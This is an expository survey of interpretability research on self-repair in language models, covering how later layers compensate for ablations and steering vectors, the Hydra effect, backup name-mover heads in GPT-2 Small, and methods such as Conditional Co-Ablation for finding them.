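# Self-repair in language models: how later layers undo changes to earlier activations

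## What compensation means and how it is measured

Compensation is the tendency of a language model's later layers to cancel part of a change to its earlier activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Interpretability researchers, who study how models arrive at their outputs, routinely make such changes. They switch off one part of a model to learn what it does, or add a vector to the activations to push the model toward a topic or mood. They want the rest of the model to carry on as before, which it often doesn't, so that they can attribute any change in the output to the part they altered.

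McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave compensation its best-known name in *The Hydra Effect*. They removed one attention layer from a model with 7 billion parameters and saw a later attention layer increase its contribution. The broader name for compensation after a removal is self-repair. Compensation after an addition has no settled name, and researchers measure it quite differently.

### The residual stream and the logits

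A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. All the models discussed here are transformers, which keep one vector, the residual stream, at each token position. This vector starts out representing the token itself, and each layer reads it and adds to it. Each attention layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. Each MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer has thousands of neurons and works on one position at a time. A component is anything that adds its output to the stream, from a whole layer down to a single neuron. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which several of the studies below use, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

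Each component only adds to the residual stream, so a later layer can undo an earlier layer's contribution only by writing a vector that points the other way.

Because the final residual stream is the sum of what the components wrote, the output can also be split by component. The model turns this stream into logits by rescaling it (the final normalization) and multiplying it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. If one holds the rescaling factor at its value from an ordinary run, each token's logit is a sum of one term per component, plus a constant. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls each term the component's direct effect. A head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the word "baseball" directly adds 0.5 to that word's logit, whatever later layers do with the head's output.

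Studies differ in which logit they score. McGrath and colleagues scored the token that the undisturbed model rated most likely, while Rushing and Nanda scored the token that came next in the real text. Both first centred the logits by subtracting the average over the vocabulary, since adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) used sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, and scored the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Half a logit in one study is therefore not quite the same quantity as half a logit in another.

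### Ablation and steering

Ablating a component means replacing its output, while the model runs, with something that carries no information about the current text. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. It is the crudest method, since it can sharply change the length of the residual stream vector and leave the model in a state that no input would produce. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts, which keeps whatever the component writes regardless of the text. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another text. The component really does produce such values, but the results are noisy. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation and still found that the result varied a good deal from one replacement to the next.

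In steering, the experimenter instead adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the residual stream h at a chosen layer, giving h + αv. This can be done at every token position or only at chosen ones. A common choice for v is the difference in means, the model's average activation on texts that express a concept minus its average on texts that express the opposite. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, built a vector for betrayal this way from 20 sentences about broken trust and 20 about trust kept. Another choice is the weights of a linear probe, a linear function fitted to predict some property from the activations.

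Ablation and steering are arithmetically the same operation, since replacing an output C with another output C′ adds the vector C′ − C to the residual stream. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all such interventions on one scale. It uses pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact claimed, and one or two neurons per model whose activation separates the true statement from the false one. On this scale, λ = +1 is the neuron's ordinary value on the statement in question, λ = −1 is its value on the partner statement, and λ = 0 is halfway between them. Setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m is the midpoint of the two ordinary values and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own.

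Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Then m = 2 and Δ = −2, so zeroing the neuron on the true statement gives a dose of −2. This is well past the value for the false statement and in the range reached by strong steering. If the two values were 3 and −3, zero would be the neutral midpoint. The dose from zeroing a component therefore depends on its activations for each pair, and the experimenter does not choose it. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference texts are balanced, though not for each pair, and the dose from resample ablation depends on the other text. Two studies that both "ablate" a component may therefore have disturbed it by very different amounts, which may help explain why their repair figures disagree.

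### Direct and total effect

The direct effect of an ablation is the change in the output when every other component keeps its value from the ordinary run. The total effect is the change when all later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream. McGrath and colleagues borrow both definitions from causal inference, along with a third, the indirect effect, which is the change when the component itself keeps its ordinary value and the later ones take the values that the intervention would give them.

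One might expect the total effect to be the larger. Removing a component takes away its own push on the logit, and it should also damage any later component that relied on its output. McGrath and colleagues started from this expectation and found the reverse for most layers and prompts. (How far the two numbers differ is the subject of the next section.)

The gap is informative because of how the two quantities are built. If nothing downstream depends on a head's output, and the final rescaling stays as it was, then removing the head changes the logit by exactly the loss of its direct effect. Any difference has to come from something later in the model that changed. Rushing and Nanda turn this into a formula:

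self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Ablating the head brings this effect to about zero, a change of −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model made up three fifths of the loss.

The result can also be negative. If the same ablation had lowered the logit by 0.8, the formula would give −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, meaning that later components did their own work worse because an input was missing. But a negative value means breakage only when the head's direct effect is positive. Some heads lower the correct token's logit in ordinary runs. If we remove a head with a direct effect of −0.5 and later components limit the rise in the logit to 0.2, the formula again gives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, even though the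 model compensated.

Breakage is clearest in early layers. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating these layers has a large total effect even though their direct effect is close to zero, since nearly all they contribute passes through later layers. A component that writes at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the next-token logit, because an attention head must first carry its output to the final position. The formula is therefore most useful for components in the later half of a model. A near-zero value for an early component does not mean that nothing downstream compensated, because breakage in one place can offset repair in another and the formula measures only the net effect.

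Several researchers split the net figure into parts. McGrath and colleagues sum the changes in direct effect over all attention and MLP layers after the ablated one, with the rescaling factor frozen, and call the total the compensatory effect. Rushing and Nanda add a term for the change in the rescaling itself. Gupta and colleagues do the same accounting in terms of damage. The deficit is the direct contribution that the targeted heads lose, and the harm is the loss in the output. The total repair is the deficit minus the harm, which they divide among heads that normally suppress the answer, all other components, and the final normalization.

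Their accounting also covers damage short of removal. In Pythia-410M, they stored the weights of ten attention heads at very low precision, with deliberately poor calibration. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's output fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the model compensated for 1.16. The heads were still running, so repair does not happen only when a component's output is removed or replaced with a foreign one.

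### Two ways to leave the output unchanged

A repair of 0.3 logits says that something later changed. It does not say what kind of change it was, and a toy model by McGrath and colleagues shows why. There is one input u, one upstream component x that copies it (so x = u in an ordinary run), and an output y that adds to x the response f of a downstream component:

y = x + f(x, u)

Two kinds of response f leave y unchanged when we ablate the upstream component by setting x = 0. The first is erasure, f = −x. The downstream component always writes the opposite of what the upstream one wrote, so y is 0 before and after the ablation. The second is self-repair in the narrow sense, where f = 0 when x = u and f = u for any other x. The downstream component writes nothing in ordinary runs and supplies the missing u after the ablation, so y equals u both before and after.

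The measured repair is u in both cases. Setting x to 0 lowers the output by u when later parts are held fixed, and doesn't change the output when they are allowed to change. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish a component that has stopped cancelling from one that has started to contribute.

The difference matters for steering. McGrath and colleagues consider only the ablation x = 0, but the same functions also give an answer for an injection that raises x. With u = 2:

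| Downstream response | Ordinary run, x = 2 | Ablation, x = 0 | Injection, x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f = −x | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, otherwise u | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

An erasing component removes the injection completely. The stand-in lets it through and, in this crude version, adds to it. So a model that repairs an ablation may or may not resist a steering vector along the same direction, depending on which kind of response produced the repair.

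Real components fall between these extremes. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that reads it and subtracts 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Zeroing the early component leaves the later one with nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of the x predicted from the direct effect. The formula counts the 0.7x difference as repair, although no component has replaced the lost output. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

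Ahmad and colleagues point out that a single ablation cannot distinguish a component that switches on when the signal drops from one that was already cancelling part of it, because it tests only one size of disturbance. Testing several sizes helps because a component that switches on stays flat until the signal falls below some level and then rises, whereas an existing cancellation shrinks in proportion to the signal. On their true/false task, most of the downstream units they examined responded almost linearly within the range of ordinary activations, and most of those opposed the upstream signal before any intervention. They argue from this that self-repair in general is the weakening of opposition that was already present. This general claim goes well beyond their measurements, which come mainly from one task at one answer token, with a smaller check on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2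 Small. Rushing and Nanda, who studied many heads on ordinary text, concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely.

### Following an injected vector

Steering has no agreed equivalent of the self-repair formula. People usually inject vectors into early or middle layers so that later layers will act on them, and a vector's direct effect on a logit is a poor guide to what those layers will do. Researchers instead run the same text with and without the injection and compare the two runs in three ways.

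The simplest measure is a projection, which subtracts the undisturbed residual stream from the disturbed one at each later layer and measures how much of the difference still lies along the injected vector. Hahami and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that the projection decays exponentially over the layers after the injection. Components can only add to the residual stream, so a falling projection means that later components, on balance, wrote against the vector. This is good evidence of compensation along that one direction.

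Raw projections are easy to misread across layers because the residual stream grows longer with depth. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of how traits pass from one model to the next in training, reports a mean projection that climbs from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27. Divided by the length of the stream at each layer, the projection is 0.19 at layer 8 and 0.42 at both layer 16 and layer 24, so it rises far more gently and levels off by the middle of the model. The remedy is to divide by the stream's length and to say whether a reported decay is absolute or relative.

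The other reason is that a concept's direction changes from layer to layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared steering vectors for the same property at different depths in four models. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was about 0.5 for layers two apart and close to chance for layers eight apart. The exception was a vector for a risk-taking persona, whose similarity stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. For the other vectors, a later layer could represent the concept at full strength and still show almost no projection onto the vector from eight layers earlier.

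A wider measure uses the whole difference between the two runs, both its size and its direction. Its size relative to the undisturbed stream shows whether the disturbance is growing or dying out, whatever its direction. Its angle to a reference direction shows what it has turned into. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors at every layer to reproduce the gains in reasoning that a model gets from reinforcement learning, then compared the shift caused by an early vector with the vectors trained for later layers. The early vectors did not simply turn into the later ones. *Steering Awareness* (2025) studied a model trained further to detect injections. For all 18 concepts tried, the shift turned steadily between layers 28 and 41 toward a single direction tied to detection, which a projection onto the original vector would not have shown.

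The cosine between the disturbed and undisturbed streams can return toward 1 even if no later layer touches the disturbance, because the stream around it may grow. For example, a perpendicular change of length 5 in a stream of length 10 gives a cosine of about 0.89. If the change stays the same and the stream grows to length 100, the cosine exceeds 0.998. Hahami and colleagues also report that the cosine returns toward 1 and count this as recovery, but the falling projection is the part of their evidence that points to active cancellation.

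The size of the change in activations also does not predict what the model will do. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) measured how far a trained vector moves the average activation at the next layer. Vectors at early and middle layers improved task performance most, even though they moved the average only slightly and less than vectors near the output did.

The third measure is the model's behaviour, which is usually what steering is meant to change. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. With the injection at layer 2, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The projection onto the injected vector decays in this same model, so an injection can still affect behaviour after its projection has faded. In a version with five sentences, injecting at layer 2 made all 32 heads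 in layer 3 shift their attention from the final token toward the right sentence. This suggests that information about the injection can reach a different token position within a layer or so, after which what happens at the original position no longer decides the answer.

Injections at layers 11 to 20 left the model's answers at chance or below. Decay probably doesn't explain this, because a later injection has fewer layers in which to decay. A more likely explanation, which Hahami and colleagues also give, is that too few layers remain to turn the disturbance into an answer.

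In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to rate how happy or sad a story was, and steered it toward one emotion by injecting a vector at a single layer. Difference-in-means vectors shifted the ratings. Vectors taken from linear probes had no effect, and the researchers attribute this to later layers correcting the change. Both kinds of vector represent the same emotion in the same model, so a failure to steer can depend on the choice of vector as well as on the concept.

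Behavioural tests need controls too. When Hahami and colleagues asked the model whether it had detected an injection, strong injections at layer 0 made "YES" much more likely, and detection accuracy seemed to reach 97%. They then injected the same vectors and asked questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The logit of "YES" minus that of "NO" rose by 3.22 on these questions, compared with 3.19 on the question about the injection.

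## How much of an ablation is undone

Most of the commonly cited figures for self-repair come from two studies of models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from one model on one kind of prompt, and in 2024 Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several models on ordinary text. In both studies, later components usually compensated for part of the loss, but the share varies a lot with the component, the text and the model.

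### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, each cut off just before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they resample-ablated each layer in turn at the final token position.

"The Hydra Effect" gave each layer two scores, its direct effect and the total effect of ablating it. If both measured importance, they should rank the layers similarly, but they correlated poorly in all but the late layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

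To see where the difference arose, the researchers recorded every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In their main example, they removed attention layer 18, and the direct effect of attention layer 20 on the answer rose. The other later attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLP layers lowered the answer's logit in the ordinary run and lowered it less after the ablation. Attention layer 20 also compensated in the second example. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout (randomly switching off units during training), so the effect doesn't require it.

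A direct effect measures only a layer's direct contribution to one token's logit, so the other attention layers may have used layer 18's output for something else even though their direct effects changed little. For the same reason, we can't tell from this measurement whether layer 20 replaced only layer 18's missing contribution to that logit or also other information that layer 18 would have passed on.

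Since two examples prove little, the researchers then computed the compensatory effect for every layer and prompt. For an ablation of attention layer m, it is

CE = Σ ΔDE(attention layer l, for l > m) + Σ ΔDE(MLP layer l, for l ≥ m)

where ΔDE is the change in a layer's direct effect. The MLP sum starts at m itself because, in this model, the MLP layer comes after the attention layer with the same number.

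Suppose an attention layer has a direct effect of 2.0. Removing it raises the direct effect of one later attention layer from 0.1 to 0.9, and the combined direct effect of the later MLP layers from −1.0 to −0.4. The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0, ignoring any change in the final rescaling.

For each attention layer, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the layer's direct effect on each prompt to the compensatory effect. The slope is the share of the lost direct effect that later layers restore, and the variance explained measures how consistently they do so across prompts.

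The line fits badly in the early layers, which have almost no direct effect to lose, and in the very late layers, which have few others after them. The fit is closest at layer 23, where it accounts for 92% of the variance. This means that layer 23's contribution on a given prompt predicts quite accurately how much the later layers will restore, not that they restore 92% of it. The slope is below one at every layer past layer 13. In the middle layers, where the responses are strongest, later layers restored roughly 70% of the lost logit, so removing one of these layers still lowers the answer's logit by a little under a third of its direct effect.

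The source of the compensation also shifts with depth. After ablations of earlier layers, later attention layers supplied a good part of the response. By layer 22, the response of the MLP layers predicted the compensation much better than that of the attention layers, and at layer 23 the MLP layers supplied nearly all of it. The most regular compensation in the study therefore comes from MLP layers that were already pushing the answer down and that push less once the answer has less support. This has little to do with the process the name "hydra effect" suggests, in which one attention layer takes over from another. In the toy model from the previous section, it is closer to erasure than to a stand-in, so these layers should also resist a steering vector in the same direction.

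### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a large change, and short factual prompts are a narrow sample of language. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated attention heads one at a time in several Pythia and GPT-2 models and in Llama-7B. They used text from The Pile, the large mixed collection on which the Pythia models were trained. The sample was a million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer for the others.

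Averaged over all this text, removing a head in Pythia-1B often did less harm than its direct effect implied. This average is hard to interpret because a head has a sizeable direct effect on only a small minority of tokens. To compare models, Rushing and Nanda kept the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was highest, about 20,000 out of a million. They chose these tokens to measure repair of what the head actually does, and the results give little information about the other 98%.

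On these tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model family. The amount differed widely between heads, even within one layer, and Rushing and Nanda reject any rule that later components restore a fixed share, such as 70%, of every late head's direct effect. Some repair appeared even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No attention or MLP layer follows those heads, so only the final normalization could have produced this repair.

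Self-repair varies widely between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. For two of the heads, later layers clearly make up for part of the loss on average, but on individual tokens the repair was often far smaller or far larger than the direct effect. Another head, in layer 20, has a substantial direct effect, but that effect has no clear relation to how much the logit changes when the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may restore nearly all of what this head contributes. Correlations stayed weak when they ablated single heads, although they had suspected that the weak correlations in the 2023 study came from the crudeness of ablating whole layers.

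Sometimes the repair is larger than the loss. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and after its removal the later components add 0.7 more than before. The logit then rises by 0.2, and the model predicts the token better without a head that had been helping. This can happen because each later component responds to the whole altered residual stream, and no mechanism matches their combined response to the size of the loss. Resample ablation adds another disturbance, since the replacement output comes from an unrelated text and later components respond to that too. The neurons that respond most strongly also differ from prompt to prompt.

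The scatter makes an average percentage nearly meaningless. If a head has direct effects of 1.0 and 0.01 on two tokens, and repair restores 0.5 and 0.05, the repaired fractions are 50% and 500%. Their mean is 275%, although later components restored only 0.55 of a total loss of 1.01. Rushing and Nanda found that they could not interpret raw fractions like these. When they needed a percentage, they kept only the tokens with the highest direct effects and limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%. This removes the absurd values but also hides every overshoot, and it counts a token on which the ablation caused further damage as having zero repair. Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the average repair by the average loss, which gives 54% in the two-token example.

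Differences in the prompts and scored tokens probably explain much of the gap between the orderly relation that the 2023 study found at layer 23 and Rushing and Nanda's results. The 2023 study used only short factual questions that the model could answer, and scored the token to which the model gave the highest probability. Rushing and Nanda scored the real next word in their texts, to which the model sometimes gave a low probability. Neither study ran the other's design on its own models.

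### The share restored in larger models

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the share undone depends on model size by comparing six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Mary-and-John sentences. Retrieval heads are the attention heads that find the right name earlier in the sentence and raise its logit. In each model, the team removed or weakened enough of these heads to take away about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then measured how far the right name's lead over the wrong one fell on 2,000 prompts they hadn't used to choose the heads.

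| Model | Direct contribution lost (logits) | Fall in the right name's lead (logits) | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means the correct name's lead grew. On average, the three smaller models were slightly better at the task after the ablation, while the two largest recovered only a third of the loss.

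The share restored also depends on how much is removed. In a separate comparison, the researchers zeroed the ten strongest heads in each model, which removed between 1.3 and 3.7 logits. The share restored was then about 80% in the smallest model, compared with 108% for the milder ablation, and about 29% in the largest. Repair also depends on which components are left. When the researchers zeroed a random half of the heads in each model, sparing only those that suppress the answer, average repair was around zero.

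These results differ from the 70% figure for Chinchilla, which is about the same size as Pythia-6.9B. The Chinchilla figure comes from resample ablation of whole layers on factual questions, while the Pythia figures come from mostly zero ablation of chosen heads on one sentence pattern. The decline in repair with size is therefore a finding about the Pythia models on this task, with partial support from OPT, a family of models from Meta. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of the retrieval heads at low precision, 41% of the damage reached the output in the smallest OPT model and 98% in one with 6.7 billion parameters. But when they zeroed the heads instead, the larger OPT model still showed substantial repair.

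### Deleting and swapping layers

A more drastic experiment removes an attention layer and its MLP layer together. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this for each layer of four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, using text from The Pile. They also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Scores on three standard benchmarks followed the same pattern across layers.

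Most of the damage comes from the ends of the network. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading them thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, so that without it the later layers receive something they can't use. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other one barely raised perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

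Swapping two neighbouring middle layers does less harm than deleting one. Both layers still run, but the second now reads the residual stream without the first's output, and the first reads it with the second's output already added. If this does little harm, the two layers can't depend much on each other's output. Lad and colleagues suggest that some operations in these layers can run in either order, but say this needs more experiments. The swap result is consistent with McGrath and colleagues' finding that ablating one attention layer changed only a few later ones.

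The 72–95% doesn't establish self-repair, because a model can survive a deletion without repairing anything. If a layer adds little to the logits on most tokens, removing it has little effect even when no later component changes. Neighbouring layers may also be redundant. Earlier work on image networks found that networks with a residual stream tolerate the loss of a layer, while comparable networks without one don't, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* takes this as strong evidence that neighbouring layers hold similar representations. Lad and colleagues mention both redundancy and self-repair as explanations, but their experiments don't separate the two. That would require comparing the loss in the output with the direct effect of the deleted layer. Accuracy on the top token is also a coarse measure, because the right token can lose two logits and still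 come first.

Another ambiguity is whether later layers react to the missing content or simply to a large disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests this in an image model, using controls that disturb the stream at the same place and by the same amount as an ablation but are unrelated to what the removed block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. The result may not carry over to language models, but the control would suit them equally well.

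### Ablation as evidence of importance

Because of self-repair, ablation usually underestimates a component's importance. McGrath and colleagues also warn that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation, so a small change after an ablation is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

Direct effects don't solve the problem. The layer in the earlier example has a direct effect of 2.0, but removing it has an effect of only 0.6. If MLP layers were cancelling part of its output all along, its net contribution in the ordinary run was about 0.6, and the ablation gives the better account. If an attention layer instead starts contributing only after the ablation, the first layer was supplying the full 2.0, and the ablation understates its contribution. As in the toy model, the two numbers alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

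Direct effects also become less reliable the further a component is from the output, as Ahmad and colleagues point out. They argue that this is why every compensating component found so far is in a late layer. If so, the percentages above leave out any compensation in the middle of the network.

The difficulty grows when researchers ablate many components in sequence. One aim is to find a circuit, the small set of components that carries out a task. McGrath and colleagues came across the hydra effect while trying to automate this search. Suppose head A does a job and head B takes over when A is ablated. A researcher who ablates each head separately finds that neither is needed, but if they ablate A first and then test B, they find that B is essential, although it contributed almost nothing in the ordinary run.

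Rushing and Nanda reply that finding a circuit requires only separating components that matter from those that don't, and that importance is very unevenly distributed. If a task's main head has a direct effect of 2.0 and a typical head has 0.02, losing 70% of the main head's effect still leaves 0.6, thirty times the typical head's full effect, so any reasonable threshold still separates the two heads.

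The argument from partial repair is convincing for the few strongest components and less so for those near the threshold. A head with a direct effect of 0.3 and 80% repair has a measured effect of 0.06, so it ranks below an unrepaired head with an effect of 0.1. Rushing and Nanda accept that borderline components may end up on the wrong side. They also accept that repair can be complete, or more than complete, on narrow sets of prompts. For example, in the three smaller Pythia models, which have up to 1.4 billion parameters, Gupta and colleagues removed a substantial part of the retrieval heads' contribution and the right name's lead didn't fall. Researchers used the same task to map a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. The argument is therefore weakest for the small models and fixed sentence patterns that make circuits easiest to study.

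## Backup attention heads, and why a model would have them

The GPT-2 Small circuit is also where researchers first noticed self-repair. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how this model, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. When they removed the heads they had found to write the answer, the model still gave it.

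### The indirect-object circuit

A simple rule solves the task: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time, and the right name led by 3.56 logits on average.

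They traced the circuit backwards from the output with a method called path patching. To test whether a head acts on the answer, they ran the model on a sentence but replaced what that head sends to the final logits with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. They held the outputs of the other attention heads fixed. If the correct name's lead shrank, the head had been supporting that name. This measure is slightly broader than the direct effect defined earlier because it includes influence that passes through later MLP layers.

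Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from zero), increased the right name's lead, and the researchers called them name movers. At the final token, these heads give the indirect object an average attention of 0.59 and copy the name they attend to, which raises its logit. They copy names in general, not just in these sentences. When the researchers worked out what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name, that name was among the five tokens the head favoured most over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the right name's logit, and the next section covers heads of that kind.

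The name movers rely on earlier heads to pick the right name. Some of these heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has already occurred. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the final token, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John". The full circuit has 26 heads.

### Knocking out the name movers

Wang and colleagues then mean-ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name the head was copying but keeps, for example, the information that a name should come next. An average over ordinary sentences from the task would still have contained the information that one of the names occurs twice.

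The correct name's lead fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads that now directly affected the answer. They called the eight with the most influence backup name movers.

These eight heads behave differently from one another in ordinary runs. Four closely resemble the name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John". "Backup" therefore describes what they do after the knockout. The researchers chose to stop at eight, which matters because later work treats these heads as the correct answer.

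The ordinary run can be explained without any backups. A smaller circuit that leaves out both the backups and the heads that push the name down comes within 0.1 logits of the model's lead, while the full 26-head circuit is off by 0.46. But when parts of the smaller circuit are knocked out, the full model does much better than that circuit predicts. The 26-head circuit is incomplete too. When the researchers searched for the set of heads whose removal made the circuit and model disagree most, they found disagreements of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original lead. The model probably has ways of doing the task that the list of eight backups doesn't cover.

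### Finding backups with Conditional Co-Ablation

The original search worked because the researchers knew which heads to remove and which two names to compare. Ablating heads one at a time would have missed the backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a small constructed example to show why. Suppose the right name's logit receives a contribution of

q + (1 − q)b

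where q is 1 while the name movers work and 0 after their removal, and b is 1 while the backup works and 0 after its ablation. With q = 1, the contribution is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup changes nothing. Gradients don't help either, since the slope with respect to b is 1 − q, which is zero. The backup looks exactly like a head that has nothing to do with the task. But once q is 0, the contribution equals b, and ablating the backup costs the full logit.

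Their method therefore ablates every candidate head twice, with and without the known heads in place:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts (96 in the main experiment) and record the logits at the answer position.
2. Zero each candidate head alone and record how the logits change.
3. Zero the known heads together, here the three name movers, and record the new logits.
4. Keep those heads at zero, zero each candidate as well, and record how the logits change from their values in step 3.
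5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the undisturbed model:

E(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the token's ordinary probability, and v̄ is the probability-weighted average change. The result is averaged over the prompts. If zeroing a head has an effect of size 0.01 in the intact model and 0.25 after the name movers are removed, the head scores 0.24. A head with an effect of 0.30 both times scores zero, even though zeroing it has a larger effect in both cases.

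The researcher can compute this score without knowing the right answer, but the score ignores direction, so a head that starts to harm the right answer after the knockout can score as highly as one that starts to support it. On one graphics processor, the method takes about six seconds for the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 Small and about six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

Gong and colleagues tested how well this and other scores identify the eight documented backup heads. Each figure below is the chance that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing would give 0.5.

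| How heads are ranked | Chance that a backup ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Ablation of each head in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient-based estimate in the intact model | 0.67 |
| Ablation after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.76 |
| How closely a head's output size tracks the name movers' in ordinary runs | 0.93 |
| Conditional Co-Ablation | 0.94 |
| Growth in the head's direct effect on the right name's lead | 0.97 |

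Comparing the two states matters most, since measuring only the ablated model gives 0.76. The highest-scoring measure is close to the one that originally defined the eight backups, so its lead is no surprise. The score of 0.93 in ordinary runs is more informative, because it means that the intact model does contain clues to its backups, which can be found by looking at how heads vary together instead of ablating them one at a time.

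The figure of 0.94 also overstates how well the ranking works in practice. Only four of the eight documented backups are among the method's top eight heads, and six are among its top twenty. The list of eight depends on a cutoff, so some of the other heads near the top could also be backups.

As a further control, Gong and colleagues tested whether the method responds to which heads are missing or just to the amount of damage. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the right name's lead and in the size of the logit change. When they removed those sets instead of the name movers, the score for finding the backups fell to 0.40, no better than guessing.

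### Measuring what a backup repairs

A head's ablation effect can grow without the head repairing anything, so Gong and colleagues also needed a direct measure of repair. They ablate the primary heads (the ones that normally do the task) and then repeat the run while freezing one candidate, which means holding its output at the value from the ordinary run:

repair(u) = lead with the primaries ablated − lead with the primaries ablated and u frozen

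Freezing a head cancels only its response to the ablation, while ablating it would also remove its contribution in ordinary runs, which isn't repair. On the prompts tested, ablating the name movers lowered the lead from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. If freezing another head then lowered it to 2.09, that head's response would account for 0.20 logits.

Freezing all eight documented backup heads caused a further drop of 0.57 logits, so these heads do much of the repair. Freezing the eight heads the method ranked highest caused a drop of 0.90. Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, with a wide spread.

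The backups' combined direct contribution to the lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits after the knockout. As a group, they already supported the right name in the ordinary run, unlike the fully dormant backup in the constructed example. This fits poorly with Ahmad and colleagues' general claim that self-repair is the weakening of existing opposition. Freezing the backups reduced the lead by only about half of their 1.11-logit rise, probably because other components made up part of the loss.

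The measure has the same problem when it freezes one head at a time. If either of two heads can compensate for the missing primary heads, freezing one still lets the other compensate, so the measure may attribute little repair to either.

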